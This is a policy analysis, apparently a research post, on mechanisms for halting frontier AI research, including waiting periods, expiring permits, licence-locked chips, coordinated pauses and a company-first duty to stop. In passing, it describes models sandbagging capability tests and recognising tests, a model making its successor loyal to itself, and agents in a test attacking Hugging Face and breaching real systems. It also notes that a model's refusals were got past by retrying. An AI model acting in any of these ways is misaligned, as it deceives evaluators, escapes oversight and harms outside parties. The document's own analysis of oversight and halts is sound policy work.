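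Using several measures would make evasion harder. A halt could start if a model passed a set index score or if AI did more than a set share of a company's research, according to company records. A company that designed a model to do badly on the index would still have to hide how much research the model did. But each added measure could also cause a false alarm.

Companies could also train a model to fail the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this in two ways. They could train the model a little further on AI research tasks, since a sudden large improvement would suggest it already had the ability. They could also use AI to search the company's research records for signs that somebody had trained the model to underperform.

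Both methods require access to the model and to the company's records, so an outside tester who can only send questions could not use them. The further training might also expose a model that was underperforming without its developer's knowledge, which is a real possibility now that models often recognise tests. Searching the company's records would not reveal this, because nobody at the company would have planned the deception.

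### Stopping before anyone has been harmed

The political objection is the hardest to answer. A milestone halt would require a government to stop a profitable industry because of a test result, and governments have been reluctant to stop one even after an attack. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

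The British government has been no more willing. When more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support a superintelligence ban, it replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Even a campaign group, the Alliance for Secure AI, called for something "more measured", though it praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously.

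Some people support acting sooner. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". A measurement can also attract attention. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, but he had been campaigning for a ban since September, so the estimate probably did little to persuade him.

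The objection is less serious than it first appears because Congress can pass a law before the conditions for a halt are met. Congress might act only after an incident worse than the one in July, but its law could order a halt at a milestone that AI had not yet reached. The halt could then begin without further harm. This works only if the incident comes early enough for Congress to pass the law before AI reaches the milestone, and if the president at the time is willing to enforce it.

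## Rules under which work stops unless it is reauthorised

A halt at a milestone still depends on officials agreeing that AI has reached it and being willing to enforce the stop. Under a default-off rule, frontier work stops unless someone renews its authorisation, so it would end even if officials were slow, divided or absent. Activation time would no longer include the 62 days that heads of state needed after the July attack, only the wait until the current authorisation expired.

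Congress has put most of the US government under a rule of this kind. Federal agencies may generally spend money only while Congress renews their budgets. In the autumn of 2025 the two parties could not agree on funding, and many agencies stopped much of their work for 43 days.

### Waiting periods

The mildest such rule makes a company wait between finishing a model and using it for AI research. In Amodei's version, the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, and the company could sell the new model in the meantime. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his comparison of the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

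Anthropic's safety and security teams may still use the new model during the company's own 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

Lifland estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the shorter one by two weeks. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence instead, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

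On these figures, a wait delays the full automation of AI research by about the length of the wait, and superintelligence by two to three times that. The delays are not longer, even though every new model has to wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumed that nothing improves during a wait and reached a total of twelve weeks. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that.

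The faster the takeoff, the further the previous model falls behind the newest one. Suppose the pace of research would double every six months if companies always used their newest model. Researchers limited to a model that is 60 days old would then work at about 79% of the pace possible with the newest. If the pace would double every month, they would be two doublings behind and work at a quarter of the pace. In practice the gap would be smaller, because waiting to use new models also slows the doublings.

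A wait also limits how often a better model can help build the next one. A 60-day wait allows this at most six times a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26 times. The wait doesn't limit improvements that need no new model, such as cheaper ways to run the old one.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer delay, under which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. In a takeoff that would otherwise last nine months, researchers would be using models from before the takeoff the whole time, so AI could do little to speed up its own improvement. The rule would matter less in a slow takeoff, so the project hopes that people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept it. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

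Nine months is longer than the project's estimate of the American lead over China, so American researchers might have to use weaker AI than their Chinese competitors unless China adopted the rule too.

In November, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judged a cap on research compute to be about as good as a delay like this, or slightly better. It favoured ideally using both, because the cap slows progress immediately while the delay has more effect later.

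#### What starts the clock

A company finishes a frontier model gradually, saving partly trained versions called checkpoints along the way, so a law has to specify when the wait begins. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a checkpoint's exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the company may only run safety tests on that checkpoint or continue training it. The proposal allows training because a ban would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing and would let unused research methods pile up.

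The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If the law instead compared each model with the one just before it, a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period before a model can do AI research only when the company releases the model to the public. Patel argues that if a company cannot trust its safeguards against misuse by customers, it should certainly not let the model build its successor. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, so under Patel's rule it couldn't currently use those models to improve later ones. Outsiders would also have at least 60 days to find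 problems before a model began AI research, which would help with dangers that are now visible only inside the company. But a company might release a risky model early just to start the waiting period.

All these waits end automatically, whether or not anyone has examined the model. If a sign of danger appeared on the first day of a 60-day wait, a prepared halt that took 14 days to stop work would do so with 46 days to spare. An unprepared halt that took 135 days would stop work more than two months after researchers had begun using the model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would leave no margin even for a prepared halt.

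### Permits that expire

A stricter rule would require someone to approve the work. Under Amodei's outline of a law, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step, but the work would continue if officials never read the assessment. Congress could instead require both the assessment and a permit for either step, with the permit lapsing after, say, 30 days.

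The AI Futures Project's favourite long-term rule comes close to an expiring permit. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the risk a company will create over a coming period, and the company would have to stay under a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The rule would become an expiring permit if the government also forbade each month's work until the assessors had approved it.

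A 1% ceiling can still allow a large total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the combined risk would be about 40%. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The project chose 1% because it thought the United States might not be able to get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China.

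Permits have one clear advantage over a fixed wait because a reviewer can treat models differently. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the reviewer could refuse permission for that model and let work on safer ones continue.

An expiry date removes the need for a quick decision, but somebody still has to notice the danger. Permits help with this only if the company has to show that its work is safe. If OpenAI's permit had been about to expire in late June, the company might have had to explain its agents' messages to an outsider before continuing the test. But if reviewers had needed proof of danger to refuse renewal, they would probably have let the test go on, as the on-call staff did.

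### How much progress fits between two reviews

The choice of renewal interval depends on how fast AI is improving:

most progress between reviews = renewal interval × highest speed-up in that interval.

The table gives the result in ordinary progress, at the three paces used earlier for slow, middling and very fast takeoffs.

| Permit lasts | 2 times the ordinary pace | 4 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
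| 14 days | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 7 months |
| 30 days | 2 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| 90 days | 6 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 16 years |

Suppose again that AI becomes dangerous after three years' worth of progress. A 90-day permit issued at the start of the very fast takeoff would still be valid when the danger arrived on day 68. A one-year permit would outlast the middling takeoff as well.

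These figures assume instant reviews. If a review takes ten days and the company keeps working meanwhile, the reviewers judge the models as they stood on day 20 of a 30-day permit, and their approval covers work up to day 60. One review then has to cover 40 days of work instead of 30, which at four times the ordinary pace means more than five months of progress instead of four.

A government could also set the permit's length by deciding how much progress to allow before each renewal decision. If it allows three months' worth, the permit and the review together can take 23 days at four times the ordinary pace, so with a ten-day review the permit can last 13 days. At 16 times the pace, the two together must take less than six days, so companies would have to stop work during each ten-day review. A permit could instead expire after a set gain on a capability index, which would adjust its length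 to the pace automatically, but only if evaluators tested often enough to detect the gain.

Monthly permits would help even if nothing else was prepared. Detection would still take 68 days and enforcement five, as in the earlier estimate, but the 62-day decision would be replaced by a wait of at most 30 days for the permit to expire. The total would be 73 to 103 days instead of 135. In the middling takeoff, with 91 days of warning, the halt would be in time if the permit expired within 18 days of detection, and the chance of that is 60%. In the very fast takeoff, the 23 days of warning would end 45 days before detection.

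### Chips that need a licence to run

A company could ignore an expired permit more easily than a chip that stops working when its licence expires. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on each data-centre chip. The module would check for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and would block the chip if the key was out of date. Governments could require the modules long before using them, so the modules would suit a standby halt.

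*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal telling it to stop. If the chip instead needs a renewed licence to keep working, an owner who blocks the renewal only makes it stop sooner.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most concrete design. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential operation, such as directing data to the right place. Each circuit has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To increase it, the circuit generates a new random number and sends it to the authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number, so old licences cannot be reused. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each use of the operation reduces the allowance, and the operation stops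 when the allowance reaches zero.

To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its locking circuits without damaging the parts they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Licences would have to last for days so that a network failure did not shut down a data centre. Refusing to renew them would therefore take days to stop the work, and an American company could stop its research under orders at least as quickly. Licensing has a greater advantage over orders when the chip's owner would disobey them, particularly if the owner is abroad.

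The licence could cover a number of calculations instead of a period of time, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Chips without an internet connection could receive their licences on a physical drive, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A limit on calculations would restrict big training runs, but it would have to shrink as algorithms improved.

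The simplest licence would also stop too much. When it expired, a hospital using an existing model would lose service, as would the researchers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing a basic set of safe uses, or requiring a licence only for certain kinds of training. Either way, the chip would have to identify what kind of work it was doing, which is much harder than counting.

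The hardware for this is not ready. CNAS found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers had not designed them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. It estimated that hardening them would take 18 months to four years. More than two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed built-in enforcement among the least mature. There was still no working prototype of a secure on-chip meter for calculations. Ansari cites the same range for development and allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If manufacturers began in earnest now, enough chips would be in use by mid-2032 at the earliest, about five years after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

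A rougher version might come sooner, because it may be possible to add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. H100s already have counters that record how many calculations they perform. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach and the most vulnerable to attack, since the counters were designed for debugging and owners can reach them through the firmware. It might still be good enough for American companies with auditors on site.

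Congress has been working on a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott approved adding three chip-export bills, apparently including this one, to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports the Chip Security Act.

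The Chip Security Act would contribute little to a halt. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the location-reporting requirement and covers only chips sent or transferred abroad. The chips in OpenAI's and Anthropic's American data centres would be exempt, and a chip that reports its location can still run without anyone's permission.

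Even a perfect licence could not stop chips built without one, which includes every AI chip now in use. Some of these chips are already in places American inspectors could not check. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026.

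### How work could continue anyway

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, a licence for continuing work stays valid past its expiry date while the agency considers a renewal request that arrived on time. The Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor, north of New York City, ran for about five years beyond its original 2013 expiry date under this provision. Unless Congress exempted AI permits from it, AI work could continue after a permit expired for as long as the agency took to decide, which the permit is meant to prevent.

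Reviewers could also come to approve renewals out of habit. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. AI companies would push hard for renewal, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand such pressure. A president who opposed a halt could appoint reviewers who approved everything.

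A rule that stops work unless it is reauthorised needs enough reviewers to keep up with renewals. METR's study of progress at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If each review took that long, 30-day permits would require about three such teams per company, working in rotation. If the reviewers fell behind, harmless research would stop along with dangerous research, and officials would be tempted to issue provisional permits without review. A fixed waiting period avoids this problem because it needs no review.

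Exemptions can also let work continue without reauthorisation. During the 2025 shutdown, hundreds of thousands of federal employees kept working under exceptions, such as those for protecting life and property. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and some of what those teams learn will probably improve the company's models too. The AI Futures Project would prefer exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them.

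Larsen and Dean propose logs that would record which model did each piece of internal work and which research jobs it started. An auditor could help police exceptions by searching these logs for jobs launched by a model still in its waiting period. In an emergency, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with one incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the decision.

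A government could also misuse permits. It could punish a company it disliked by leaving its application unanswered, which is easier than defending an order in court. The AI Futures Project considers risk assessments more open to this kind of misuse than limits on compute, which apply to every company equally. Bribery would also be harder to prove with risk assessments, because an assessor could defend a favourable estimate as honest judgement. A waiting period of the same length for every company leaves the least room for favouritism, unless the agency can extend it for a single company.

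Anyone who stole the signing keys for licensed chips could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie would therefore keep backups and require several parties to sign together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. A halt would then work only if all of them refused to sign, and China could keep its own chips running by signing for itself. Requiring every government to sign would let any one of them shut down all the chips.

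## Whether companies or governments can stop faster

A company can stop its own research without waiting for a permit to expire or an official to act. But its decision doesn't bind other companies, and it may lose its lead by stopping. A government can stop every company in the country, but only after officials have learned of the danger and agreed on what to do.

| | Company acting alone | Government order |
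|---|---|---|
| How it learns of the danger | Its own monitors and staff | Mostly from companies |
| Time to decide in 2026 | Same day for OpenAI's July alert, 22 days counting from the alert in June | One day to more than four months |
| Whose work stops | Its own | Every company's in that country |
| Why it might not act | Rivals would gain ground | Politics, missing evidence, doubts about the law |

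### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began ending its cybersecurity test runs on 19 July, a day before it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes the later steps.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Days since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Active runs of the test | 0 |
| 20 July | All further runs of the test | 1 |
| 23 July | All known work using the family of models behind most of the attack | 4 |
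| 25 July | All training and inference on the main model and models derived from it | 6 |
| 29 July | A leftover version from the same family | 10 |

The company could stop a test within hours, but it took ten days to find and shut down every version of one family of models. The earlier estimate of five days for ending all research without preparation therefore looks optimistic. Canceling every research job would save some time because nobody would have to work out which model each job was using, but staff would still have to find the forgotten jobs. An up-to-date list of models and the machines they run on would help them do that.

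OpenAI also encrypted the main model and cut off researchers' access to it. It then extended its response beyond the models involved, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Part of the reason was that its upcoming model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's products kept running throughout.

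The pause was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which described the costs and delays to its research as great. But it was only partial, since smaller training runs and tests continued, and by early November Astra held the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The pause also did not address similar problems at other companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

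### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

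Amodei's view is compatible with Lifland's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic will have its next model six weeks later than planned and could lose customers as a result. But its researchers can keep improving their methods before the January run, so the model will probably be better than one started in November.

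Delaying a big run is therefore expensive and gains very little time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work from the teams that make its models more capable. The reassignment might slow research more than the delay does, but Lifland's estimate does not cover this effect.

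Outsiders learned of the delay only on 30 November, after the original start date had passed. If Anthropic had secretly begun the run on time, its competitors would have had no easy way to tell.

### From promises to conditions

Companies have promised for years to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years, but it does not explain how to measure that chance or which rivals would qualify.

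In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise had no legal force. Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* that the companies had not defined the thresholds. They planned to do so before the next summit.

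In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. That June, its essay *When AI builds itself* argued that, besides changing who is in front, slowing down alone could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". But Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

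On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They had counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

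The argument that other companies would catch up is reasonable if the leading company really is more careful than they are. But every company can believe that about itself, and then none of them stops. A conditional promise to stop avoids this problem, but only if someone can verify that the conditions hold.

The promises have also been poor predictors of behaviour. Nine months after dropping its commitments, Anthropic delayed a run. Two years after the Seoul summit, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A government could not base an emergency plan on such inconsistent behaviour.

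The newest promises are voluntary too. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### Coordinated pausing

A 2023 proposal tried to solve the problem of stopping alone. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that developers stop together whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model. Their scheme has five steps:

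1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who take the same measures with their own similar models.
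4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

This could be as quick as a company stopping alone, because no government has to decide anything. Alaga and Schuett also recommend that developers prepare by planning other uses for the chips a pause would free, and by not promising release dates they might have to miss.

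The scheme has two important gaps. Alaga and Schuett do not define which models count as similar, so a rival could argue that its own models were different. They were also less certain that developers should stop doing related research than that they should stop publishing it. In a software-only takeoff, a halt mainly has to stop the research itself.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes companies pause. Nicholas Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, assessed how American competition law would treat them. The table gives his view, from Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

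| Why companies pause | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure on each company | Little | Rivals may carry on |
| An agreement among the companies | High | A court could strike it down |
| Separate contracts with one shared auditor | Lower, but still real | One company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| A law that requires it | Largely disappears | Congress has to pass it |

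### Why competitors may not agree to stop

The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A coordinated pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

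Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and could owe triple damages if it lost.

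Felstead points out that a pause works better if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but each of these steps also helps to prove that they made an illegal agreement.

AI companies were sued over a proposed slowdown before they had paused. On 12 September, Anthropic's Amodei proposed slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action accusing the four companies of an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own, but that kind of slowdown covers the fewest companies.

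Some of the proposed remedies would be too slow in an emergency. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. In the middling takeoff, which gives 91 days of warning, the answer might come too late. Companies would have to ask now, before they know whether they will need to pause.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could instead publish general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. But guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the subscribers.

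The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection but excludes agreements to restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend the law to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, provided they are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a much broader antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

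The suspicion is fair, since companies that can agree to slow down can also agree to offer customers less for their money. That is a reason to oppose a broad antitrust exemption, but it has less force against a law that requires companies to stop under stated conditions, because companies that obey such a law are not conspiring.

### The company stops first and the government confirms

A law could combine a company's speed with a government's reach. It would list signs of danger that oblige a company to stop, such as agents breaking into systems outside their task. A company that saw one would stop all research that makes its models more capable and notify the government immediately. The government would then have a fixed time, say seven days, to confirm the stop, extend it to other companies or lift it.

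American nuclear plants already follow a similar rule. Their licences list conditions under which operators must shut down the reactor without waiting for permission. The operators then have to tell the regulator within four hours of starting the shutdown.

The table compares this design with the alternatives, using the earlier figures for a prepared halt: seven days to detect the danger, five for a government to decide and two to stop the work. It assumes the company decides within hours.

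| Arrangement | The company that saw the danger stops | Its rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company acts alone | Day 9 | Not at all |
| Prepared government order | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Company first, government decides within seven days | Day 9 | Day 16 at the latest |
| Company first, rivals stop provisionally on notice | Day 9 | Day 9 |

The last three would all be in time in the very fast takeoff, which gives 23 days of warning. The duty would help even without better monitoring. If detection still took 68 days and stopping the work took five, the first company would stop on day 73 instead of day 135, which is soon enough in the middling takeoff.

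The time limit matters because rivals keep working while the government decides. At four times the ordinary pace, they would make about four weeks' progress in seven days, which a leading company could probably accept. If the government took 62 days, they would make eight months' progress, and few companies would risk stopping first. At 16 times the ordinary pace, rivals would make nearly four months' progress in just seven days, so a close rival could take the lead. In a takeoff that fast, rivals would have to stop provisionally as soon as the first company gave notice.

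The law also has to settle what happens if the government misses its deadline. If the stop ended automatically, slow or divided officials could undo a justified halt by doing nothing. If it continued only for the company that reported the danger, companies would avoid reporting anything. A better rule would probably extend the stop to every frontier company for a limited period, perhaps 30 days. The reporting company would then fall no further behind its competitors, and the whole industry would press officials to decide.

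A company that had fallen behind might raise an alarm just to stop the leaders. Requiring an independent evaluator inside the company to confirm the basic facts would make this harder.

### Making the first stop credible

A duty to stop would have little effect if the company alone judged whether it applied, as OpenAI's decision of 27 June suggests. The triggers therefore need to be events that staff can recognise without fully understanding them. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts already lets staff pause first and investigate afterwards. The law could apply the same principle to all of a company's research, with a higher threshold for the alert and a little more time to check it.

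Someone outside management should also be able to report that a trigger has occurred. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. These evaluators could notify the government directly if the company did not stop, and could confirm a halt to rivals.

Restarting needs an outside check even more than stopping does. In July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on its own authority, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, but it sets those rules itself, and they leave both decisions to its own employees.

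The penalty for carrying on would have to exceed what a company could gain from a few more weeks of research, so a fine of a million dollars would be too small. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that the threat of lawsuits after an accident is not enough by itself to make companies act safely. A personal duty on named executives might work better than a fine, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense.

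Regular drills would test all of this. Once or twice a year, a company could stop its research for a day while evaluators looked for jobs that were still running. They might find leftover models like the ones that took OpenAI ten days to track down.

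## Why a halt fails once capability has spread

A government can stop only the companies it can reach. If a developer elsewhere has a comparable model and enough chips, and does not want to stop, AI research continues there and the halt only delays the danger. The spread of capability can therefore end the warning time even if every American company obeys a halt on the first day.

### Four routes

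| Route | Can anyone reverse it? | How quickly it erodes a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | No | At once, because the thief has the halted company's best model |
| Open release | No | Over months, as open models catch up |
| Training on a frontier model's outputs | Companies can cut off access, but the resulting models remain | Over months, up to roughly the level of the halted model |
| Falling costs | No, though limits on research and chips can slow it | Over a year or more |

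Theft is the fastest way for capability to spread. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte, which a gigabit connection can copy in a little over two hours. The company still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. IFP believes that well-resourced state hackers can already steal a model's weights. Even if investigators found the stolen file, they could not know whether other copies existed.

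A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the developer can then never again monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Safeguards inside the model are weak protection. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The US government could forbid American companies to publish more weights, but the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which an American order would not bind.

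In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. This saves much of the compute that the better model's developer spent on reinforcement learning. American companies can close the accounts they catch doing this, but they can't undo the training. A halt that still let outside users run the better model would leave it available for copying. But that model would no longer improve, so distillation could bring a competitor close to its level but probably not far beyond.

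Falling costs let more people do what only a few could afford before. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, compared with the roughly 47-fold drop expected from the average trend. AISI found a similar difference between two models released five months apart. On hacking tasks that both always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

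These are the costs of running models. The compute needed to train them matters more for a limit on chips, and IFP thinks the amount needed to reach a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 10^24 in two years, the most MIRI's draft agreement would allow. At MIRI's estimate of threefold a year, the same drop would take about four years. A halt would slow the trend, because American companies do much of the research behind it, but researchers elsewhere could keep finding and publishing better methods.

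### How far behind the others are

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated three to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. The lag in hacking was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Earlier in the year, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

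Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth.

The same problem makes individual releases easy to overrate. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described an overnight reset of the AI race. But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall.

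More recent reports are mixed on how far Chinese models lag. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave them up to nine months behind. A week later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newest open model had matched an American model within 93 days, though it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index.

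Even the shorter estimates leave enough time for a 14-day prepared halt. But if an unprepared halt took 135 days and the lag were four months, anyone could download a model as capable as the one that first caused alarm before American companies had stopped work.

A competitor can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. As Mowshowitz puts it, "the months are denser now". If the leading companies progress at twice the ordinary pace, a competitor six months behind has a year's worth of ordinary progress to make up. At four times the pace, it has two years' worth, so stealing the leader's model would save it much more work.

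### Whether a US halt would slow China too

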